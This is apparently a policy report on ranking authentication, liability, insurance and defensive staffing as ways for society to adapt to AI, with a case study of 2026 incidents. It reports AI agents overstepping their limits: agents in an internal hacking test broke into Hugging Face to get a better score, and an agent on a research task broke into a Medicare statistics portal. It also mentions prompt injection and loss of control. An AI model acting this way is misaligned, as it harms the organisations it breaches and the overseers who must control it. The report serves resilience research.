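# How to rank authentication, liability, insurance and defensive staffing as investments in resilience to AI

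## The four mechanisms and the need to rank them

Adaptation to artificial intelligence (AI) means changing laws, institutions and infrastructure, rather than the AI systems themselves, so that systems already in circulation do less harm. In climate policy, similarly, building flood defences and changing crops count as adaptation, while cutting emissions counts as mitigation. Four old kinds of adaptation apply to almost any hazard: checking identity, making someone pay for harm, insuring against loss and employing defenders. Governments, firms and charities now have to decide how much money and political effort each of the four deserves as more capable AI spreads.

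### What adaptation means

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as lowering the harm that society should expect "from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability". The definition holds fixed what AI systems can do and how widely people have access to them, so it excludes training a model to refuse dangerous requests and banning the model. A bank adapts when it starts asking for a second proof of identity because AI has made impersonation easy.

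Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation largely on grounds of cost. The computing to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As the price falls, more organisations can build a given capability, and a government that wants to supervise all of them must eventually supervise small firms and private citizens. Anyone can also cheaply strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published. Restrictions block good uses along with bad ones, since a model without knowledge of virology can't help medical students with the subject any more than it can help terrorists. They still want restrictions on models, with adaptation alongside them.

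They then describe five steps by which harm comes about. Someone develops a capability, it diffuses, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, a first harmful event follows, and that event leads to further damage. Adaptation acts on the last three steps. Avoiding means making the harmful use rarer or harder, defending means stopping the use from causing the first harm, and remedying means limiting the damage afterwards.

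British road safety is an example of this. Road deaths reached a post-war peak of 7,985 in 1966, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1989), the record of Parliament. The transport research company TRL (2026) reported 1,538 deaths in 2025, even though cars had not become rarer or slower. Our World in Data's *How Britain built some of the world's safest roads* (2025) reports that deaths per mile driven have fallen 22-fold since 1950.

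If the crash counts as the first harm, the measures are fairly easy to sort. The 1967 drink-driving law belongs under avoidance. Driving while incapable through drink was already an offence, but police struggled to prove it. The new law set a measurable blood alcohol limit and came with breathalysers, and yearly deaths in drink-driving crashes have since dropped from 1,640 to about 300. Roundabouts and motorway barriers are defences, because people still drive badly but fewer of them hit someone head-on. One American study of 24 junctions converted to roundabouts found 76% fewer crashes with injuries. Seat belts, airbags and crumple zones are remedies, because they work once the crash is happening.

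A measure's category depends on which event counts as the first harm. If it is the injury, a seat belt is a defence. Bernardi and colleagues concede that in accidents this choice is a matter of stipulation, so their three categories are more useful for finding gaps than for deciding which measure is best. Road deaths per mile were already falling between 1950 and 1966, before the drink-driving law and the seat belt rules, and many measures overlapped afterwards, so the total does not show how much each one contributed.

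### Authentication, liability, insurance and defensive staffing

An adaptation mechanism is an arrangement that reduces the harm done by a technology already in wide use, without restricting the technology itself.

Authentication means checking that a person, device or program is the one it claims to be. British shops long relied on a customer's signature, until cards with a chip and a four-digit number replaced it. The number became compulsory in equipped shops on 14 February 2006. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, credits the change with a 95% reduction in losses to counterfeit cards over twenty years. But a check of this kind protects only the transactions it covers, and thieves moved to others. In 2005, as the new cards were coming in, total card fraud fell by 13% while fraud by internet, phone and mail order grew by 21%, according to industry figures reported by the law firm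 Pinsent Masons. Remote purchase fraud still cost £215 million in the first half of 2025, and criminals now trick customers into handing over the one-time passcodes meant to protect them.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, which may or may not require proof of fault. The best-known case extending it to a new machine is *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (Cardozo, 1916). Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer and was thrown out when a wheel made of defective wood collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm and had not inspected it. Under the older rule, a careless manufacturer was liable only to its direct buyer, here the dealer, with exceptions for things like mislabelled poison. Cardozo held that a manufacturer also owes a duty of care to others if it knows that the product will endanger people when badly made and that people other than the buyer will use it without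 testing it again.

The dissenting chief judge in *MacPherson v. Buick* pointed out that the supplier had already delivered 80,000 wheels to Buick and that none had proved defective. He had a point about how much checking a court can expect of a manufacturer. Cardozo left open whether the maker of a component should also be liable to the final user. Both questions arise with AI, where one company may publish a model, a second modify it and a third deploy it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful ends.

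Insurance spreads losses by collecting premiums from many people and compensating those who suffer a loss. Fire insurance developed in London after the Great Fire of 1666. The companies soon preferred putting out fires to paying for rebuilding, so they hired firefighters and fixed plates to the houses they covered (Read 2016, for the London Museum).

Defensive staffing means employing people to prevent and detect attacks and repair the damage, whether they work for a government, a firm or a shared service. Fire brigades are an older equivalent, and London's began with insurers. Ten of the insurers' brigades merged on 1 January 1833 to save the cost of competing crews, according to the London Fire Brigade. In 1861 a warehouse fire near Tooley Street burned for two weeks and did millions of pounds' worth of damage, and the insurers asked Parliament to take over firefighting. London Fire Brigade's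 *Metropolitan Fire Brigade* dates the public service that followed to 1866.

Private insurers paid for London's firefighters for well over a century, until a single enormous fire led the state to take over the job. Such a fire exposes insurers to correlated loss, meaning damage to many insured parties at once from a common cause. How much insurance can do about AI risk depends heavily on whether AI will cause losses of this kind.

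The four mechanisms act at different points in the chain of harm. A login check mostly defends, by stopping an attack that someone has already attempted. Liability acts both before and after harm. Bernardi and colleagues observe that a penalty comes after the event but has its main effect beforehand, by making people expect punishment. The payment itself is a remedy for the victim. Insurance is chiefly a remedy, although an insurer can also demand precautions. Defenders can act at every point by hunting for intruders, closing the holes that intruders would use, and restoring systems that go down.

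### Why an order of priority is needed

Bengio and colleagues include multi-factor authentication (a login that requires more than a password), liability frameworks and insurance among their examples of measures for societal resilience, which they define as a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. They do not rank these examples, and they say there is little concrete evidence of how well most of the measures work against AI-related harm. Bernardi and colleagues also decline to judge the merits of the measures they suggest, but they ask anyone choosing among them to weigh cost-effectiveness and the effect on beneficial activity.

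Society has to rank the four mechanisms even if it invests in all of them. Engineers use the term defence in depth for stacking several imperfect protections so that no single failure is fatal. This is a reasonable approach, but it doesn't determine where the next pound should go. The engineer who could replace a hospital's login system is often the same person who would rebuild it after an attack, and a legislature that devotes a session to liability rules has less time for anything else. The benefits of resilience are also diffuse, which, as Bengio and colleagues note, leads individual firms to spend too little on it.

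Some measures are limited more by time than by money. Britain made front-seat belts compulsory seventeen years after road deaths peaked, and belts for everyone in the car eight years after that. Bernardi and colleagues point out that decades passed between wide understanding of the harm from smoking and the measures to reduce it. This complicates any ranking, because a measure that takes ten years to put in place may have to start first even if a quicker one does more good per pound today.

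The mechanisms also depend on one another, so investing in them in the wrong order wastes money. The old drink-driving law did little until the police could prove their case. Liability for an AI-enabled attack has the same weakness if nobody can establish who carried it out.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) proposes using evidence about how AI is spreading to choose investments. The paper is about abilities that people gain by combining a model with other resources, such as sensitive biological data. Evidence about AI's spread helps in deciding which hospitals, banks or power companies to protect first, but it does not help much in choosing between a better login and a bigger security team for a hospital. That choice calls for tests of the mechanisms themselves, covering autonomous agents, fast change, breadth of capability, the need for attribution,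 and cost.

### Three ways in which AI differs

The successes on the roads, at the shop till and in the courts came under conditions that may not hold for AI. Bernardi's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, which also uses the road example, warns that AI is spreading unusually fast and widely. Three differences between AI and these cases matter for the four mechanisms.

An autonomous agent is an AI system that carries out a long task with tools and without a person directing each step. Bengio and colleagues note that this makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm. The earlier mechanisms acted on a person at the critical moment, such as a driver who feared losing his licence or a thief who needed the number for a stolen card. An agent has no licence or savings to lose, so any legal deterrence has to reach the people who built it or set it going.

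AI also improves quickly. Cardozo justified his ruling partly by saying that precedents from the stagecoach era did not fit modern travel, and courts then had years to develop rules that did. Bengio and colleagues report that within a single year, ending in late 2025, the coding tasks that agents could reliably complete grew from those that take a human programmer under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 studies that compare AI with nuclear technology, raises the possibility that the most relevant analogy changes faster than researchers can study it. AI also spreads quickly. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once a developer releases the weights.

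Slow adaptation is worst where damage is permanent, because there may be no second attempt. But AI progress also gives defenders better tools. AI agents already find previously unknown software flaws, so a firm with someone to repair them can do so before an attacker exploits them. Bengio and colleagues are uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

Finally, the same general-purpose model may be able to write software, explain laboratory methods and compose a persuasive letter. After chip cards arrived, fraud moved from shop counters to the telephone, and fraudsters who made that move had to learn new skills. A general-purpose system makes such moves easier. It also limits what narrow measures can achieve. Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, for example, does not protect a bank. The four mechanisms are therefore attractive partly because they can address many risks,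 though some are broader than others. Bengio and colleagues list insurance as useful across many risks, but multi-factor authentication only under cyberattacks and liability only under synthetic media. Those are examples rather than findings, and liability at least has an obvious use elsewhere.

### Who, or what, does the harm

Harm involving AI comes from two sources that call for different responses. A person may use an AI system to do damage, such as by having it write fraudulent emails, or an AI agent may do unintended damage by acting outside its instructions. Bengio and colleagues draw a similar line between malicious use and malfunctions. They class loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, as a malfunction. Bernardi and colleagues note that some such cases need not involve a "user" at all, but they mostly use "loss of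 control" for a slower process in which institutions hand over one decision after another to AI until people no longer oversee them.

Some protections work against both human attackers and AI systems acting on their own. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) makes this argument about rules for monitoring bioengineering equipment, which would restrict a rogue AI system and a terrorist alike. Similarly, a login that refuses a stolen password does so whether a person or a program typed it. Liability depends more on which of them caused the harm. A criminal who uses AI is the obvious defendant, if the police can find him. When an agent exceeds its instructions, a court has to choose among the person who gave the task, the company that deployed the agent and the developer who trained it, and each may be able to show that it did nothing unusual.

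The distinction is not always clear, because a user may word a lawful task carelessly, and a criminal's agent may go further than the criminal asked. In such cases it helps to know who instructed the agent, what the instruction was, and which of the agent's actions went beyond it.

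## Five tests for a mechanism, and the criteria others propose

Identity checks, liability, insurance and security staff work so differently that comparing them requires questions that apply to all four. Each mechanism scores 0, 1 or 2 on each of the five questions below, and higher is always better. This report's own rubric combines concerns that other writers raise separately, and nobody has checked whether higher scores are associated with less harm.

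| Test | Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agents | Does the mechanism still work when an AI agent carries out every step? | It relies on the attacker being slow, frightened or visibly human | It stops some agents, or works only if whoever runs the agent cooperates | It works equally well against people and agents |
| Fast change | Once in place, does it keep protecting people as attackers' tools improve? | New models defeat it, and updating takes longer than the warning lasts | It weakens, and only some operators can update it in time | It does not weaken, or routine updates keep pace |
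| Breadth | Does it protect more than one field? | It guards against one kind of attack in one field | It covers several kinds of attack in one field, or other fields after a redesign | The same arrangement works in unrelated fields |
| Attribution | Whom must somebody identify before it works? | The attacker | A party who must pay or act, such as a bank or an agent's owner | Nobody |
| Cost | What does it cost in money, effort and liberty, and who bears that cost? | It costs about as much as it saves, or it monitors or restricts many innocent people | The cost is moderate, or falls on people who gain little | The cost is low and falls mostly on those who benefit or could prevent the harm |

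A mechanism supported only by argument scores at most 1. A 2 requires a record of the mechanism working, except on attribution, where the wording of a law or contract can be enough. A 1 can therefore mean either middling performance or a promising measure that nobody has tried, and anyone using the scores should note which.

The rule is strict because the evidence is poor. Bengio and colleagues put multi-factor authentication among the measures that help a society resist a shock, and liability and insurance among those that help it adapt afterwards, but their examples come from precedents that did not involve AI. Many measures are at an early stage or lack systematic evaluation, and the same measure may work differently in places with other languages, incomes or institutions. There is also little information about which AI risks are most likely, so even a proven measure may protect against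 the wrong one. Bengio and colleagues describe a cycle of forecasting, small trials and repeated measurement as a way to learn more.

The four mechanisms also overlap. Bengio and colleagues describe liability and insurance as ways of distributing the cost of harm, which affects how much others invest in protection. If an insurer makes a firm install better logins and break-ins fall, both the logins and the insurance can be credited with the drop, so adding their benefits together would count the same prevented break-ins twice.

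### Agents that are allowed in

A picture puzzle meant to tell people from programs scores 0 on the first test once programs can solve it. A score of 2 would require trials or real incidents in which agents tried to get past a mechanism and did no better than people.

Trials also need to cover agents that have permission to use the system. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. The agent may follow them as though they came from its user, so a system that blocks every intruder can still fail.

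Limiting what an agent can do once inside helps with this. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brian Jackson gives the example of an agent that enters thousands of orders for a part instead of one. A cap on orders per hour contains the damage whether the agent malfunctioned or a criminal took it over. Jackson also recommends logging each agent's identity with its actions, as firms already do for employees.

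### Fast change: rolling out and updating

Rollout time is how long it takes to put a measure in place. Update time is how long it takes to change the measure after attackers find a way round it. A hospital may need two years to install new software but only an afternoon to change its settings. The score for fast change depends only on update time. Rollout time belongs beside the score, in months, because a slow rollout is mainly a reason to start early.

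How early depends on how much warning defenders get. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period when the most advanced models can already do something dangerous but the ability has not yet spread. During that period, defenders know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

The buffer ends because the cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly, as it did with GPT-3. This is a bigger problem for a rule meant to keep a fixed ability scarce, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, than for one aimed at the few most expensive models. Toner imagines a world in which bomb-makers need less uranium each year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

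Researchers can estimate the buffer by checking how old closed models are when open-weight models match them. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months since January 2026, measured on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the lag for hacking at 4 to 7 months. Its earlier estimate, for open models released between January and September 2025, was 6 to 10 months.

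The range in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short security tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as closed models released in February. On simulated company networks, where an attack takes many steps, it did about as well as one released the previous November. AISI gives the network result less weight because it ran fewer of those tests. The newest estimate, from October, is in Lee and Barry (2026), *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, which compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. The lag in cyber capabilities may therefore have stopped shrinking, although Epoch AI and AISI use different tests.

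How far open models appear to lag depends heavily on the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a similar result for a later open model in a joint British and American test. But Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report drawing on WIRED, says the evaluation company Vals found a smaller difference when models attacked simulated corporate networks. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the goals and an open DeepSeek model met 73%. Each DeepSeek attempt cost two or three dollars, compared with 17 to 46 dollars for OpenAI's, so an attacker could afford many more.

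The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests also understate how far open models lag, by almost a factor of two. Private tests may exaggerate the lag, though, if they run open models through outside providers that degrade their performance.

Suppose that the buffer is four months and that a government starts a two-year programme at the first warning. The rollout then finishes 24 − 4 = 20 months after the buffer ends. With a seven-month buffer the gap is 17 months, and with an eight-month buffer it is 16. If rollout proceeds at a steady pace, a sixth of the sites have protection when a four-month buffer ends, so the order in which sites get it matters a great deal.

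The programme may still be worth doing. If it gives every hospital a copy of its records on a machine with no network connection, better hacking software still can't reach that machine, so the hospitals are exposed for 20 months and then have lasting protection. A filter that recognises the malicious programs of one generation of models has to be updated for the next. Suppose a new generation appears every six months, each with its own four-month warning. If an update takes one month, it is ready in time for every generation, but if it takes six, the filter is out of date for two months in every six for as long as anyone relies on it.

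Attackers can also move faster than a buffer measured in months would suggest. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic of open releases says that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Updates also need people to make them. After a wave of critical software flaws emerged in October 2026, Lambert (2026) cited a report in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. Lambert thought this looked like the system working, because more people were trying to patch the internet.

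One good result at launch does not show how well a measure will work against later models. A score of 2 on this test therefore requires repeated measurements against successive generations of models, or records showing that operators updated the measure quickly enough.

### Breadth, attribution and cost

Evidence of breadth must show that a measure has been used in at least two unrelated fields, because a general description can easily make a measure seem to cover everything. For example, "emergency planning" covers both a power cut and an epidemic, but the plans themselves may have little in common.

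Fields also depend on one another. Bengio and colleagues describe how New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. A broad mechanism has an advantage because it may protect both the airport and the railway.

A narrow measure may still be the best investment if the threat it addresses is serious enough. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes the materials harder to get, whether or not the attacker used AI. It would score 0 for breadth, but a country worried about engineered diseases should probably adopt it.

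A mechanism's score on the attribution test depends on who has to be found for it to work. A criminal court needs the attacker, but a rule that makes a bank refund a defrauded customer needs only the bank, which the customer can already identify. An engineer restoring a power station needs to know what went wrong, which may be clear long before anyone knows who was behind it. Jackson uses "forensic attribution" mainly in this last sense, to mean finding out quickly what happened and how to prevent it next time. The best evidence for a score is the share of cases in which the mechanism paid out or kept working while the attacker remained unknown.

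An insurer is easy to identify, but if its policy excludes attacks by foreign states, payment may still depend on who the attacker was. It may also be unclear who must pay when an agent exceeds its instructions.

Money is the easiest cost to count, provided that the count includes upkeep. Jackson recommends that power and water companies keep a way of running without AI, and accepts that this means paying to maintain a less efficient system alongside the automated one. A measure can also take up users' time and cause failed logins. Who pays also matters. Simons and colleagues acknowledge the objection that talk of resilience can pass responsibility to people downstream, who must then adjust to a technology they did not choose. If a company deploys a careless agent and its customers have to hire guards against it, the measure may work well, but the wrong people are paying for it.

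Loss of civil liberty belongs under cost because cheap surveillance would otherwise rank well. Automatic monitoring of every message takes little effort from users and may work against many kinds of crime. Identity checks can also harm honest people by shutting out those without documents, ending anonymous use of a service, and leaving records that the police or thieves later want. Evidence on these harms should cover who lost access, what records remain, who can see them and whether people can appeal.

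Kapoor and Narayanan give two examples of overreach by the US government. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any information about bomb-making on the internet. The law that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and proposed that it always be able to read private messages. Court rulings and executive action eventually ended these restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible.

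The five scores are more useful listed separately than added up, because the total can mislead. Cheap mass surveillance could get full marks on four tests and 0 on the fifth because it harms liberty, and still score 8 out of 10. The tests also overlap, because agents are part of the reason that attacks change quickly. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar difficulty in measuring how ready countries are for AI risks. It notes how hard it is to weight many related variables, and it gives no overall score in its trial assessment of Australia.

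### What other writers would measure

Toner's criterion is whether society uses the buffer well. She thinks it can be lengthened by a limited delay before dangerous abilities become widely available, or by better forecasting. If a trial shows six months ahead that a capability is coming, a four-month buffer becomes ten months. She wants ambitious projects, such as helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security, but acknowledges that the specific measures she lists may not be the right ones.

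She also acknowledges that the approach could fail if several threats arrive at once, or if critical infrastructure proves too hard to overhaul. It could also fail if somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in public hands much better at hacking, which would leave hardly any buffer. Her argument covers only misuse by people. She is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of machines more capable than themselves. The buffer is therefore a good guide to timing for misuse, but it gives little help in choosing between two measures that would both be ready in time.

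Kapoor and Narayanan care more about where defences are placed. Keeping dangerous models out of circulation relies on a single chokepoint, and one discovery that makes training much cheaper could break it. Resilience spreads defences across society. They point to early internet worms, which people countered with better browsers, faster patching and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. Automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no person could match. These tools were free to all, but defenders had an advantage because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

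This history is encouraging mainly for organisations that have someone to run the tools. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the earlier transition was painful, that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and that schools, hospitals and small government agencies are still poorly defended.

They judge government action by how extraordinary it is, and give three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, especially where less restrictive alternatives exist. It restricts the liberty of people not directly responsible for the harm. And it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. The second mark helps in assessing liability. Making a company pay for damage by its own agent burdens the party responsible, but making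 the publisher of an open-weight model pay for a stranger's attack is closer to the kind of burden they object to.

Gandhi and colleagues propose judging countries by their vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Vulnerability covers background conditions that expose a society to harm, coping capacity covers the resources to respond and recover straight after a shock, and adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies that reduce the risk. For cyberattacks, a country's reliance on digital services would count towards vulnerability, its number of security professionals and speed of patching towards coping capacity, and its training and security standards towards adaptive capacity. Staffing thus falls under both capacities, as people available now and as people in training.

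This helps find gaps but is less useful for ranking the four mechanisms. The summary list of cyber indicators includes neither liability nor insurance. One suggested indicator estimates the supply of security professionals from the number of users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That number could double without any hospital hiring a security professional. The Australian trial also had no definition of adequate resilience and no comparable scores for other countries, so Gandhi and colleagues could not easily tell whether Australia's results were good.

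Simons and colleagues apply the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, assessing how each company strengthens or weakens society's resilience. A company increases vulnerability as its agents spread, especially into critical infrastructure. It increases coping capacity by giving customers monitoring tools and help with incidents, and adaptive capacity by restricting risky uses, testing its agents aggressively and publishing what went wrong. The researchers tried the method on Microsoft's public documents. Such documents are easy to obtain, but a company can publish good policies that its customers ignore.

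Jackson's standard is net benefit over time, meaning AI's benefits minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. In Jackson's hypothetical example, one country gets advanced AI first, and another gets it later but has 5% lower costs from AI incidents. With enough time, the second country can overtake the first.

A hypothetical example shows when this matters. Suppose AI brings each country 100 units of benefit a year, and the first country loses 90 of them to incidents and keeps 10. The second country starts two years later, loses 5% less (85.5 a year) and keeps 14.5. Its total benefit catches up about six and a half years after the first country starts. If the first country loses only 20 a year, the same 5% advantage takes 162 years to close the gap. Resilience spending is therefore a much better investment if AI turns out to be very harmful, and nobody yet knows whether it will.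 Jackson's calculation also leaves out who gains and who loses within a country, which the cost test has to consider.

Charitable funders, particularly in the effective altruism movement, often use importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good it would do to solve a problem, tractability is how much progress extra resources would bring, and neglectedness is how few resources the problem already gets. In a common version the three multiply:

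good per extra pound = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (percentage solved per 1% more resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra pound)

The last factor is neglectedness. An extra £10,000 raises a £1 million budget by 1% and a £100 million budget by 0.01%. If the other two factors are equal, the money does a hundred times more good in the smaller field. None of the five tests measures neglectedness. They can help show which mechanism works best, but the next pound may still do more good if spent on a weaker mechanism that almost nobody funds.

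### Where the criteria disagree

A law could make developers wait six months before publishing the weights of a model that is good at hacking. Such a law restricts the technology, so it isn't an adaptation mechanism, but it would give all four mechanisms more time. It does well by Toner's criterion because it could extend a four-month buffer to ten months. She already favours the current practice of keeping the best models private for a while, although a legal requirement goes further.

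Kapoor and Narayanan would rank this law lower because it would act before the harm occurred and burden publishers rather than attackers. If a president imposed it by emergency order, it would have all three marks of an extraordinary intervention. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and they find it reasonable to take some modest measures that give defenders more time. Their disagreement with Toner is therefore about how much a few months are worth. The case for the delay is fairly strong if hospitals and power companies would use the time to fix their systems, but if they would do nothing, the delay would restrict publishers for very little benefit.

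The criteria split differently on paying for security staff in small hospitals and town councils. Kapoor and Narayanan want more defensive capacity in such places, and extra staff would raise a country's coping capacity in the framework of Gandhi and colleagues. A funder would probably find the work important and neglected, but might score it lower on tractability. As Kapoor and Narayanan explain, resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and the American government has built up decades of procedures and veto points that obstruct all of these. Restricting a few AI companies is much easier, which is partly why it tempts governments.

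## Break-ins by AI agents in 2026: who noticed and who was identified

In mid-2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of two organisations, though nobody at OpenAI intended it. The organisations were Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, and Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Hugging Face noticed the intruder within days but could not tell who was behind it. Services Australia did not know about the break-in until OpenAI emailed it almost twelve weeks later.

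### Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, over a weekend. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), released on 16 July, a language model sorted its security alerts, and a pattern across several of them exposed the intrusion. Staff then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, which took hours instead of the usual days. The company closed the security hole, rebuilt the affected machines, cancelled the stolen credentials, brought in outside investigators and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

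Even with that log, they could not tell whose agents these were. They knew an autonomous system had carried out the whole attack, but not which language model powered it. It could have been a company's hosted model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model running without safeguards. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker only as an AI agent framework.

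OpenAI discovered partly by accident that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its staff gave a talk about the incident in August, and the programmer Willison (2026) set out the sequence in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, apparently to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI. Three days later, its staff identified an attack on the company's own systems. While investigating, they found credentials for Hugging Face, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them. OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible only after this exchange.

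OpenAI (2026) admitted this publicly the next day. The agents had been taking an internal test of hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, and had attacked Hugging Face to get a better result. OpenAI says its security team found the activity internally, but acknowledges that Hugging Face had already begun containing it when the two companies made contact. Both accounts can be true, since each company was looking at its own network.

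In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) named an internal research model as the main driver of the attack. Outsiders had never used that model, so Hugging Face had no examples of its behaviour to compare with the log.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier chances to step in. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* traces the behaviour back to May, more than two months before the attack. OpenAI's records were good enough to trace the attack afterwards, but nobody used them in time to prevent it.

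The account of how OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents also comes mostly from OpenAI. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the week in which OpenAI did not recognise its own agents.

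### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent had an ordinary research task, looking up spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*.

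At around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or other personal information.

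OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs by its agents. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September the team emailed an address where the public can report security flaws to Services Australia. Agency staff read the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

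The email came just under 83 days after the break-in. (The count is 84 if you use the American date of the break-in and the Australian date of the email.) For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done, but for at least 29 it knew and did not tell Services Australia.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained this second delay to a parliamentary inquiry in October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned to notify people even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach might not have been discovered without OpenAI's email. He called the break-in "not super-sophisticated", so the agency had missed something that was not especially hard to catch.

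Services Australia had defenders, including a security centre that operates around the clock. But GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reported that national auditors found the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". The agency agreed to ten recommendations, according to the audit office, ANAO. In the same audit, 82% of government bodies of one type said they had an incident response plan, but these were self-assessments, and a plan is of little use until somebody notices an incident.

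The table counts days from the start of each break-in.

| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation notices the break-in itself | 5 at most | Never |
| OpenAI recognises its own agents | 9 | 54 at most |
| The organisation learns who was responsible | 9 | 84, when staff read the email |

The Australian Medicare break-in may have come to light only because of the one at Hugging Face. By late July OpenAI was reviewing the Hugging Face attack and its models' wider activity, and by 12 August it had recorded the Medicare break-in. If Hugging Face had also been slow to notice its break-in, OpenAI might have started looking later.

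### Other incidents

OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. At least five Australian federal and state government websites were involved, including, according to TechRadar, services holding crime statistics and fire records in New South Wales. What happened at Services Australia is a reason not to assume that most of these organisations had noticed the incidents.

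Even with complete records, finding such incidents is expensive. OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search, a rate of over $180 million a year. It was using about 7,000 specialised processors to search some 50,000 terabytes of data.

*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had disclosed similar break-ins at three organizations during tests that went back to April. Anthropic therefore disclosed the break-ins at least three months after the earliest of those tests, although this does not show how long it took to discover them. In October the company told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites.

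### What the four mechanisms contributed

Authentication did little to keep the agents out. At Hugging Face they had stolen credentials, and a login that checks only for a valid credential admits anyone who has one. The Medicare agent needed no account or password, so better logins for staff would not have stopped it. Some protection, not necessarily a login, stopped the agent at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but it then tried another agency. Credentials were more useful after the break-ins. Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access by cancelling them, and when the two companies compared notes on them, they discovered that they were investigating the same attack.

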